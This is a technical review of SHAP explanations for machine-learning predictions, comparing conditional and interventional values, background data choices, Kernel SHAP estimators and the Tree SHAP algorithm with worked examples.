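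Frye and colleagues also tested explanations of outliers. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden switch. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features read the opposite of the others. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the largest values. Interventional SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more. It failed because it splices together cases with the switch on and off, which creates new outliers. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors, but it used the exact distribution that generated the data, which analysts rarely know.

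For feature selection, Frye and colleagues' most useful result is that conditional SHAP can approximate how informative features are without any retraining, provided that the model is good and the conditional distributions are known. If a model predicts the true probability of each outcome, the conditional value of a coalition is the probability of the outcome given only the features in that coalition, which is what an ideal model trained on those features alone would predict. Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use, predicting whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of the ten features, and divided the accuracy among the features with the Shapley formula. The result agreed with the averaged conditional SHAP values of a single forest trained on all ten.

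Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, propose four ways to estimate those distributions:

- Assume that the features jointly follow a normal distribution, for which a standard formula gives the distribution of the missing features.
- Keep each feature's own distribution and use a normal model only for the dependence between features (a Gaussian copula).
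- Reuse the training cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the current case on the known features.
- Use weighted training cases when few features are known, and one of the normal-based methods when many are.

They tested these methods on simulated data, where they could compute the true conditional values. With three equally correlated features and a linear model, the standard interventional estimate was worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues, however, found interventional SHAP more accurate in a test on smartphone motion data, where they repeatedly drew four features and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three.

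These results do not conflict, because each test defined the correct answer differently. Aas and colleagues used the conditional SHAP value, while Janzing and colleagues used the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which for a linear model is exactly the interventional value. The experiments show how well programs compute a chosen quantity, but not which quantity to choose.

### Explaining the model or the data

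Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are true to the model because only features the model uses can get credit. Conditional values also credit features for the information they share with others, which makes them true to the data.

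Their example of the first purpose is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and changed as many as ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost bound to happen in a linear model, where the interventional value is exactly how much the score changes when a feature moves to its average. The result still confirms that conditional values are a poor guide to changing a model's output, since an applicant who follows them may change features that have no effect on it.

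For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues looked for genes that influence the response to a cancer drug. They took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. Then they fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value, using both interventional and conditional SHAP. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking had recovered more of the 40 genes. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the others, including some that affect the response. Interventional SHAP gives the discarded genes zero, whereas conditional SHAP gives them part of the credit.

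The same sharing also benefits genes that merely correlate with influential ones, so a high conditional value is a reason to test a gene further but doesn't establish that it has an effect. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression whose penalty spreads weight across correlated features. Interventional SHAP then found about as many of the true genes as the conditional values had. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional values took six hours of preparation. The choice of model can therefore matter as much in feature selection as the choice of value function.

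Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received some of the credit and the other features received less. This can help detect proxies for a feature that a developer deliberately left out of the model. But adding correlated features to the explanation can also lower a feature's rank even though its role in the model has not changed.

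### Background data

After choosing a value function, the analyst still has to choose the background data, the sample that supplies values for missing features. In a linear model, interventional SHAP measures each feature from its mean in this sample. If each year of age adds 0.1 days to a predicted hospital stay, a 70-year-old's age contributes +2 days against a background of patients whose average age is 50, but −0.5 days against a ward whose average is 75. Both figures are correct because each compares the patient with a different group.

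Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which two features that the model treats identically get different SHAP values because of the background data. The model adds two independent inputs, each of which can be 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the case being explained. If the first input is 2 in 90% of the background cases and the second in only 10%, their SHAP values are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues consider it reasonable, because an unusual value does more to explain why a prediction differs from the average. Their reasoning is sound for explaining deviations, but it makes a feature's place in a SHAP ranking depend on the comparison group as well as the model. If the background patients are much younger than the patients under study, age will rise in the ranking even though the model is the same.

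Another option is to use one reference case, or baseline, instead of a sample. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Baseline Shapley, and averaging it over baselines drawn from the background data gives interventional SHAP. A single baseline lets the analyst tailor the comparison. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline of the same age gives age no credit, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a list of conditions on the model itself, including Dummy and invariance to units of measurement. The analyst still has to choose the baseline, though, and they acknowledge that in some situations no single one is compelling.

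### A criticism from logic

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, reject averaging over values for the missing features, however those values are chosen. They ask instead which features guarantee a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

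One of their classifiers has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. It returns 3 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns 4 if $x_2 = 1$ and 0 if $x_2 = 0$. If both inputs are 1, the output is 3, and $x_2$ is irrelevant because $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees that output. The average output is 2.5, which rises to 3 if we know only that $x_1 = 1$ and to 3.5 if we know only that $x_2 = 1$. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is therefore the average of +0.5 and −0.5, which is 0, and the SHAP value of $x_2$ is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5. SHAP attributes the prediction's entire difference from the average to the irrelevant feature. Because the inputs are independent, the conditional and interventional SHAP values are the same.

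Such cases also occur in real classifiers. In a published decision tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, at least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than some relevant feature for 151 of the 768 possible inputs. In a tree for judging ripeness, this happened for 82 of 486. These counts treat every possible input as equally likely, so the rate among real patients or fruit could be higher or lower.

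One objection is that the outputs 0, 3 and 4 may be class labels, which can't be meaningfully averaged. This applies to some of the examples, but not to those in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), where the output is 0 or 1 and its average is a probability. In one of these, an irrelevant feature has a score of 0.17, while each of the three relevant features has a score of −0.12.

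A stronger reply is that sufficiency and SHAP measure different things. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already described minimal sufficient sets and Shapley values as two equally valid kinds of explanation. The sets identify the features needed for the prediction on this one input, while Shapley values give average weights over inputs around it. In the two-input example, learning only that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 2.5 to 3.5, and SHAP reflects that change. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that an irrelevant feature is never needed either to keep a prediction or to change it, so giving it the most credit will mislead people. They are right about anyone who thinks SHAP values show which features guarantee a decision or would overturn it. SHAP was not defined to show this, but users may well expect it to.

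In 2025 Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed keeping the Shapley formula but changing the value function. In one version, a coalition is worth 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature cannot turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its Shapley value is always zero. In the two-input example, $x_1$ now gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. However, the Shapley values no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. The new function can also be too coarse when the output is numerical. In a linear model, only the full set of features with nonzero coefficients fixes the output exactly, so those features all get equal shares unless the analyst allows a margin of error.

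Huang and Marques-Silva use "feature selection" to mean selecting features to explain one prediction. In their two-input example, $x_2$ is irrelevant when $x_1 = 1$ but determines the output when $x_1 = 0$. A model retrained without $x_2$ could not distinguish cases where the output should be 0 from those where it should be 4.

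## Kernel SHAP, an estimate for any model

An exact SHAP value depends on the values of all $2^M$ coalitions of $M$ features, more than a billion when $M = 30$. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, estimates all $M$ SHAP values from a much smaller sample of coalitions. It works for any model because it only needs to run the model on chosen inputs.

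### Sampling random orders

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to average over a sample of orders. Permutation sampling draws a random order, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. It repeats this with new orders and averages each feature's contributions. Local accuracy holds for any number of sampled orders because it holds in each one. The estimates are also unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over repeated runs.

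Estimates from sampled orders are noisy. In the hospital example, A adds 6 days in one order and 12 in the other, so an estimate from a single order misses the true value of 9 by 3 days. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. Permutation sampling also makes limited use of each model run, because a coalition's value affects only two estimates, one for the feature that completed the coalition and one for the feature that joins next.

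### A regression that returns Shapley values

Kernel SHAP uses every coalition's value to estimate every feature. Like LIME, it fits an additive model to the outputs for many variants of the input. Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper gives the weights for which the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The regression minimises

$$\sum_{0<|S|<M} \pi(|S|)\Big[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2, \qquad \pi(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

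The function $\pi$ is the Shapley kernel. With four features, it gives each coalition of one feature a weight of 3/(4·1·3) = 0.25, each coalition of two a weight of 3/(6·2·2) = 0.125, and each coalition of three a weight of 0.25. For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must be exact for these two. This means $\phi_0$ must equal the average prediction, and $\phi_0$ plus all the attributions must equal the prediction being explained.

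In the hospital example, the constraints require $\phi_0 = 10$ and $\phi_A + \phi_B = 14$. Only the two single-feature coalitions remain, with equal weights, so the regression minimises $(\phi_A - 6)^2 + (\phi_B - 2)^2$. Since 6 and 2 sum to 8, which is 6 less than 14, the best fit adds 3 to each, giving the Shapley values 9 and 5.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a short general proof. The weights depend only on a coalition's size, so all features play the same role in the regression, and the solution has an explicit form:

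$$\phi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{M}+\sum_{0<|S|<M}\frac{M\,\mathbf{1}[i\in S]-|S|}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}\;v(S).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[i\in S]$ is 1 if $S$ contains $i$ and 0 otherwise. If $S$ contains $i$, the numerator is $M-|S|$ and cancels that factor in the denominator. If not, the numerator is $-|S|$ and cancels the factor $|S|$, leaving a minus sign. This gives the weights of the Shapley formula. With four features, for instance, $v(\{A,B\})$ enters A's attribution with a weight of +1/12 and $v(\{B\})$ with −1/12, so together they contribute 1/12 of what A adds to B.

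Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988, which Lundberg and Lee found while preparing their paper.

### The algorithm and its cost

With more than a few features, Kernel SHAP solves this regression on a sample of coalitions:

1. Run the model on the case to be explained and on every row of background data. This gives the prediction, $v(N)$, and the average prediction, $v(\emptyset)$.
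2. Draw coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel.
3. For each coalition, copy the case's values of the known features into every background row, run the model on the altered rows, and average the outputs.
4. Fit the additive model to these averages by least squares, subject to the two constraints.

Step 2 already draws coalitions with large weights more often, so step 4 weights every draw equally. If the budget covers all coalitions of a given size, the program in the SHAP library evaluates each of them once instead of sampling them.

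Step 3 takes most of the time. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) tested estimators on breast-cancer data with 30 features, using 50 background rows and, in one comparison, 2,281 coalitions. At that setting, one prediction takes 2,281 × 50 = 114,050 model runs, compared with about 54 billion for the exact values. Ranking the features by their SHAP values for 1,000 patients would take about 114 million runs.

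Kernel SHAP uses the interventional expectation by default, as Sarpong and Commey note. An analyst can get conditional values by changing only step 3.

### The 2017 efficiency test

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and with Shapley sampling values, which are estimated by sampling separately for each feature. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other only 3 of 100. For one feature in each tree, they repeated the estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the spread. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than Shapley sampling for the same accuracy, particularly with a lasso penalty on the regression. The penalty suits the second tree because 97 of its attributions are zero. LIME's values could differ considerably from the SHAP values, and more samples would not close that gap, because LIME's weights define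 a different regression.

Two features in two trees are weak evidence for a general advantage, and the paper gives no error figures. Musco and Witter later compared the SHAP library's versions of Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling on eight datasets, with ten coalitions per feature. Kernel SHAP had the lower average error on six and permutation sampling on two. Several differences were small, such as 0.0117 against 0.0119 on one dataset.

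### Paired sampling and convergence checks

A regression on too few coalitions can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose the expected output is 1 if A and B are both known and 0 otherwise, while a third feature, C, has no effect. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the sample consists of {A}, {B} and {A, C}, which all have a value of 0, the best fit gives 0 to A, 1/2 to B and 1/2 to C. Permutation sampling would always give C a value of 0, since adding C never changes the output in any order. This matters for feature selection, because a feature with no effect should rank last.

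Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed a simple remedy called paired sampling. Whenever the program draws a coalition, it also evaluates the coalition of all the other features. In the example this adds {B, C}, which also has a value of 0, and the fit becomes exact. On four datasets, Kernel SHAP without pairing needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples for the same accuracy, and 9 times as many on average.

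Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairing works by splitting any value function into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. The even part contributes nothing to the Shapley values. In the hospital example, it is 17 days for the empty and full coalitions and 14 for A or B alone, so adding A changes it by −3 if A comes first and by +3 if A comes second, and the two changes cancel. Paired sampling separates the two parts, so the even part no longer affects the estimates. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves the related result that, with pairing, Kernel SHAP's estimates are identical to those from a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. Pairing isn't guaranteed to help, since it halves the number of independent draws, but it reduced the error on every dataset in Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison.

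Covert and Lee also proposed a rule for when to stop sampling. Kernel SHAP's estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows, but its designers had given no guidance on sample size. Covert and Lee estimate the standard deviation of each SHAP value during the run, and stop when the largest is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest SHAP values. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, the program can also forecast how many more it needs, and it can calculate a confidence interval for each value. These intervals cover only the error from sampling coalitions, not any change in the results from using different background data. The stopping rule is also too loose for some feature-selection problems, because features near a cut-off may differ by less than 1% of that gap, and their order could still be due to chance.

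Covert and Lee could not prove that Kernel SHAP is unbiased, and an estimator that converges to the exact values can still be biased at any given sample size. They derived an unbiased version, but it needed 40 to 422 times as many samples as the original, even when both used paired sampling. The original's bias was negligible in their tests, so they recommend using the original.

### Leverage scores and the limits of any guarantee

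Lundberg and Lee had no proof that sampling coalitions in proportion to the kernel was a good choice. Musco and Witter instead sample in proportion to leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a single observation can influence a regression. They prove that the leverage score of a coalition $S$ is $1/\binom{M}{|S|}$, so every size from 1 to $M-1$ has the same total score. Their method, Leverage SHAP, can therefore pick a size at random and then a random coalition of that size. With 30 features, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of 1 or 29 features 26% of the time, compared with 7% for Leverage SHAP. Across datasets and sample sizes, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP.

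Leverage SHAP also comes with a guarantee for a finite sample. For a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, a number of coalitions of the order of $M\log M + M/\epsilon$ is enough to ensure, with high probability, that

$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2,$$

where $\tilde\phi$ are the estimates, $\phi$ the true Shapley values, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ the sum of squares over the features. The factor $\gamma$ measures how badly an additive model fits the value function, so strong interactions weaken the guarantee. It was below 1 for at least three quarters of the predictions on each of the four small datasets where Musco and Witter could compute it. Their released program draws a fixed number of coalitions of each size, which the proof does not strictly cover. Tyler Chen and colleagues have since proved finite-sample guarantees for Kernel SHAP as well.

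The bound limits the total error over all features, so the error in a small attribution can still be large relative to that attribution. Musco and Witter show that no efficient method can guarantee that every estimate is within a constant factor of the true attribution. For example, a value function might be zero for every coalition except one. The features in that coalition have nonzero Shapley values, but a method that can only query coalitions may have to try nearly all $2^M$ of them to find it. An estimate of zero from a sample therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature.

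### Surrogate models

Kernel SHAP approximates the value function with an additive model and uses its coefficients as the Shapley value estimates. More recent estimators replace the additive model with a more flexible surrogate whose Shapley values can still be computed exactly. *ShaplEIG* (2026) treats Kernel SHAP as the linear case of this approach. Decision trees are a common surrogate. They are trained to predict a coalition's value from the zeros and ones that mark which features are known.

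A surrogate that fits badly would give wrong Shapley values no matter how many coalitions the program sampled. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, solve this with the additivity axiom, which implies that the Shapley values of $v$ are those of the surrogate plus those of the error it leaves. Their method computes the surrogate's values exactly and estimates the error's values by sampling. To keep the result unbiased, it fits the surrogate on nine tenths of the coalitions, estimates the correction on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth. They call the version with trees Tree MSR. The table shows their results with 40 coalitions per feature, averaged over eight datasets. The error is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values.

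| Estimator | Average error | Proven properties |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | Unbiased |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | Converges to the exact values; finite-sample guarantee |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | Converges to the exact values; finite-sample guarantee |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | Unbiased; finite-sample guarantee that depends on the surrogate's fit |

Kernel SHAP's typical error, after taking square roots, was about 3% of the overall size of the attributions, and Tree MSR's was about 1%. With a small sample, however, Tree MSR does worse than Kernel SHAP.

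Fumagalli and colleagues' own estimator, OddSHAP, uses trees only to find the most important interactions in the odd part of the value function, then includes them in a regression. With 10,000 coalitions, Leverage SHAP's error was at least 6 times as large as OddSHAP's, and 62 times as large on the breast-cancer data. OddSHAP still converges to the exact values, but its running time, excluding the model runs, grows with the cube of the number of coalitions. A competing estimator by Zhou and colleagues assumes that interactions involve at most four features. It was more accurate than OddSHAP on most of the tree models but much less accurate on the two neural networks. The best estimator therefore depends on the model as well as the budget.

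*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) applies the combination of surrogate and correction to interactions between features. *ShaplEIG* and *ShapleyOG* (2026) use a Gaussian process, a model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, to choose the next coalitions based on the values observed so far.

All these estimators treat the value function as a black box, which wastes computation when its structure is known. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses that structure for causal Shapley values, where learning a feature means setting it in the world. In the river example, setting the level in the town makes rainfall and the upstream level irrelevant to the damage, so the eight coalitions have at most four different values. The paper's algorithm evaluates each distinct case once and obtains exact Shapley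 values without evaluating every coalition.

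## Tree SHAP, exact values for tree ensembles

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions about their features, such as whether a patient has a fever. Each question is a split, and each series of answers ends at a leaf, which holds a prediction. Tree ensembles combine the predictions of many trees. A random forest averages them, while gradient boosting, the method XGBoost uses, adds them up. Kernel SHAP can only estimate SHAP values for these models because it does not use the trees' structure. Tree SHAP uses that structure to compute the values exactly, in time that depends on the size of the trees rather than the number of coalitions.

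### The fault in older importance measures

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, introduced Tree SHAP because the usual importance measures for trees are inconsistent, meaning that a feature's importance can fall when its effect on the model grows. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show this with two small models. Model A outputs 80 if a patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B does the same but adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common. For a patient with both symptoms, the expected outputs and SHAP values are as follows.

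| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom known | 20 | 25 |
| Only fever known | 40 | 45 |
| Only cough known | 40 | 50 |
| Both known | 80 | 90 |
| **SHAP value of fever** | 30 | 30 |
| **SHAP value of cough** | 30 | 35 |

In Model A, cough adds 20 to the prediction if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. In Model B it adds 25 or 45, which gives a SHAP value of 35. The SHAP value is 5 higher in Model B because both marginal contributions are 5 higher.

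An older method, which Ando Saabas described in a 2014 blog post, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature at that split. Model A's tree splits on fever first, so the average goes from 20 to 40 to 80, which gives fever 20 and cough 40. Model B's tree splits on cough first, so the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, which gives cough 25 and fever 40. Cough's attribution falls from 40 to 25, even though cough matters more in Model B.

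Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trace the fault to Saabas's method computing the same marginal contributions as SHAP, but only for the one order in which the features appear on the path. This can distort the results badly. Suppose a tree outputs 1 only when ten independent yes-or-no features are all "yes", each with probability 1/2. For an input where all ten are "yes", the feature at the top gets 1/1024 and the one at the bottom gets 1/2, even though all ten have the same role. Training usually puts the most informative features near the top, where the method gives them the least credit. The problem would disappear in an infinite ensemble of fully grown random trees on binary features, because every order would occur equally often.

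Gain, the standard importance measure for a whole dataset, has the same fault. It is the total reduction in loss from a feature's splits. With squared error as the loss, the fever split in Model A reduces the error from 1,200 to 800, and the cough splits reduce it to 0. In Model B, the cough split reduces the error from 1,425 to 800, and the fever splits reduce it to 0. Cough's gain falls from 800 in Model A to 625 in Model B because Model B splits on cough first instead of second.

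Counting a feature's splits fails for a similar reason. Each tree has one split at the top and one in each branch below it, so cough's count falls from 2 to 1 when it moves to the top. (The zeros in these models stand for small, slightly different values, so even the branch without the top symptom splits again.) Analysts who select features by gain or split count can therefore drop a feature because of its position in the trees.

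### The slow way to compute the values

A simple recursion computes the expected output for a coalition, starting at the top of the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the case. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that took it. In Model B, if we know only that the patient has a fever, half the weight goes down the cough branch to 90 and the other half goes to 0, so the expected output is 45.

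The recursion may visit every leaf, so running it for all $2^M$ coalitions of $M$ features takes $O(TL2^M)$ steps for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each. A program that recomputes the coalition values for every feature needs another factor of $M$, which *Explainable AI for Trees* includes, giving $O(TLM2^M)$.

### The fast algorithm

Additivity allows Tree SHAP to explain each leaf separately and add up the results. A leaf depends only on the features that appear on the path to it. Adding features that have no effect doesn't change the Shapley values of the others, so the calculation for a leaf can ignore every feature off its path. If $c$ is the leaf's value, its contribution to the expected output for a coalition $S$ is

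$$v_{\text{leaf}}(S) = c \prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \notin S} z_j,$$

where the products cover only the features on the path. The factor $o_j$ applies when feature $j$ is known. It is 1 if the case passes all the path's splits on $j$ and 0 if it fails any of them. The factor $z_j$ applies when $j$ is missing, and is the product of the training shares at those splits.

If the path has $d$ different features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ for this leaf is

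$$\phi_i = c\,(o_i - z_i) \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\,E_k.$$

Here $E_k$ is the sum of the products of $o_j$ and $z_j$ over all coalitions of size $k$ drawn from the other features on the path. It measures how much of the weight from coalitions of that size reaches the leaf. Tree SHAP saves computation by tracking these $d$ totals, one for each coalition size, instead of all $2^{d-1}$ coalitions. It needs a separate total for each size because the Shapley weight depends on the size.

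Tree SHAP updates the totals as it moves down the tree, using a procedure called EXTEND. When the path reaches a new feature, every existing coalition gives rise to two. One leaves the feature missing, so its size stays the same and its weight is multiplied by $z$. The other includes the feature, so its size grows by one and its weight is multiplied by $o$:

$$E_k^{\text{new}} = z\,E_k + o\,E_{k-1}.$$

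At a leaf, each feature needs totals that cover only the other features. A second procedure, UNWIND, computes these by reversing that feature's EXTEND step. The order in which features enter doesn't affect the totals, so UNWIND can remove any of them, not just the latest. When a path splits on the same feature again, the algorithm also uses UNWIND to remove the feature's old factors, then adds the feature back with updated ones. The actual program multiplies in the Shapley weights during EXTEND, but the result is the same.

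The following table traces Model B's tree for the patient with both symptoms. Only two of the tree's leaves have nonzero values. The lists give the totals for coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2.

| Step | Leaf 90 (cough and fever) | Leaf 10 (cough, no fever) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| EXTEND with cough | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| EXTEND with fever | 1/4, 1, 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 0 |
| UNWIND fever | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
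| Fever's attribution | 90 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 33.75 | 10 × (−1/2) × 3/4 = −3.75 |
| UNWIND cough instead | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 0 |
| Cough's attribution | 90 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 33.75 | 10 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1.25 |

With two features, both subset sizes have a Shapley weight of 1/2, so the totals 1/2 and 1 average to 3/4. Fever has a negative attribution at the second leaf because this patient's fever rules that leaf out. Adding the attributions from the two leaves gives 30 for fever and 35 for cough, as before.

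The running time depends on the length of the lists. In a tree of maximum depth $D$, a list has at most $D+1$ entries, so each EXTEND or UNWIND takes about $D$ steps. A leaf needs up to $D$ UNWINDs, or about $D^2$ steps, which outweighs the work at the splits. For an ensemble of $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, the total is $O(TLD^2)$. The factor $D^2$ replaces $2^M$, so with trees of depth 10 and 100 features it is 100 instead of about $10^{30}$. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction from an XGBoost model of this kind, with 1,000 trees, took 0.08 seconds.

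The difference between Tree SHAP and sampling methods matters most when an analyst needs explanations for a whole dataset. Tree SHAP has no sampling noise, but *Explainable AI for Trees* estimates that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to reduce theirs to an acceptable level for a kidney-disease model with 333 features.

### Path-dependent and interventional Tree SHAP

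The algorithm above is path-dependent Tree SHAP, which fills in missing features using the training counts stored in the tree. A second version computes the interventional expectation from background data. The SHAP library uses the interventional version by default whenever the user supplies a background dataset (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022, *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*). Supplying this dataset therefore changes both the definition of the values and the comparison group.

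Laberge and Pequignot also give the first full proof that the interventional algorithm is correct. It compares the case with one background row at a time. For a given leaf, some features may need the case's value to pass the splits on the path, and others may need the background row's value. Suppose there are $a$ features of the former kind and $b$ of the latter. If no combination of the two rows can reach the leaf, it contributes nothing. Otherwise, a coalition reaches the leaf only if it contains all $a$ features and none of the $b$. This leaves a single nonzero marginal contribution for each feature, so its share of the leaf's value $c$ has a simple formula:

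$$+\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,c \quad \text{or} \quad -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,c.$$

The positive share goes to each feature that needs the case's value, and the negative share to each that needs the background row's value.

Suppose the background row in Model B is a patient with neither symptom. Reaching the leaf worth 90 requires both of the case's symptoms, so each symptom gets 45. Reaching the leaf worth 10 requires the case's cough and the background patient's lack of fever, so this leaf adds 5 to cough and subtracts 5 from fever. Cough therefore gets 50 and fever gets 40, which add up to the difference of 90 between the two patients' predictions. Averaging over all four possible background patients gives 35 for cough and 30 for fever, the same as the path-dependent values, because the two symptoms are independent here.

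For $R$ background rows, this version takes $O(TRL)$ steps per prediction. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 rows. With that many rows and a depth of 10, the two versions take a similar amount of time, since $D^2$ is 100, but a large background dataset makes the interventional version much slower. To limit the running time, the SHAP package uses only the first 100 rows, as Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) note in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*. If the dataset is sorted by age, the comparison group will consist of the youngest or oldest patients, so drawing a random sample first is safer.

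### Equal predictions, different values

Path-dependent values can change with the structure of a tree even when its predictions do not. The training share at a split is based only on the cases that reached that split. The recursion uses this share even when the features above are missing from the coalition, and it ignores known features further down. The 2018 paper treats the result as an estimate of the conditional expectation, but when features are correlated, it can differ from both the conditional and the interventional expectation.

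Consider 100 training patients, of whom 40 have both symptoms, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough. Two trees both reproduce Model A exactly, but one splits on fever first and the other on cough. The path-dependent results for a patient with both symptoms are:

| | Fever split first | Cough split first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom known | 32 | 32 |
| Only fever known | 64 | 40 |
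| Only cough known | 40 | 64 |
| Both known | 80 | 80 |
| **Value of fever** | 36 | 12 |
| **Value of cough** | 12 | 36 |

The interventional and conditional SHAP values are both 24 for each symptom, whichever tree we use. The path-dependent value of one symptom is three times that of the other, only because of which symptom the tree splits on first.

This can even bring back the original fault. Suppose we replace the tree that splits on cough first with one that adds 10 for a cough, like Model B, but splits on fever first. Cough's path-dependent value falls from 36 to 15.5, although the model now relies on it more. The consistency theorem still holds, because it assumes that the feature's marginal contributions have not fallen. Here they fall from 32 and 40 to 13 and 18, because the coalition values depend on the tree's structure. So the guarantee protects users less than the 2018 paper's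 fever-and-cough example suggests.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge that equivalent trees can have different explanations, and say that the path-dependent version remains the most widely used because it is fast. In a large ensemble, some of these differences may cancel out because the trees split on features in different orders. Someone ranking correlated features can check for this by comparing the ranking with one from interventional values.

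### The 2018 experiments

Lundberg and colleagues showed Model A's tree to 34 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They described the output as a disease risk that rose from 20 to 80 for a person with both fever and cough, and asked participants to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches SHAP. Fewer people gave fever the larger share, and fewer still gave cough the larger share, as Saabas's method does.

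As in the 2017 sickness-score study, the two symptoms have identical roles, so this is evidence against Saabas's method but not for the Shapley value in particular. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports a study of 33 people that covered twelve cases from four small models. The Shapley-based methods matched the consensus in all twelve, but fever and cough again had interchangeable roles in every model. Model B would have been a harder test, because people would have had to decide how much more credit to give cough than fever.

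In another experiment, Lundberg and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on 11,712 tweets about airlines to predict sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), using 1,686 word features. For each of 2,928 test tweets, they used an attribution method to pick the feature that lowered the prediction most, then replaced its value with the one from a random training tweet. A good pick should raise the predicted sentiment. SHAP produced the largest total rise, ahead of Saabas's method, gain, split count and permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values increases the error.

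The last three methods were at a severe disadvantage because they rank features for the whole dataset, so each could pick only one word for all tweets. Gain and permutation picked "thank", and split count picked "to". The fair comparison is with Saabas's method, which also explains each tweet separately. SHAP did better than Saabas's method, which shows that averaging over feature orders helped, but the test covered only one real model and only the most negative feature.

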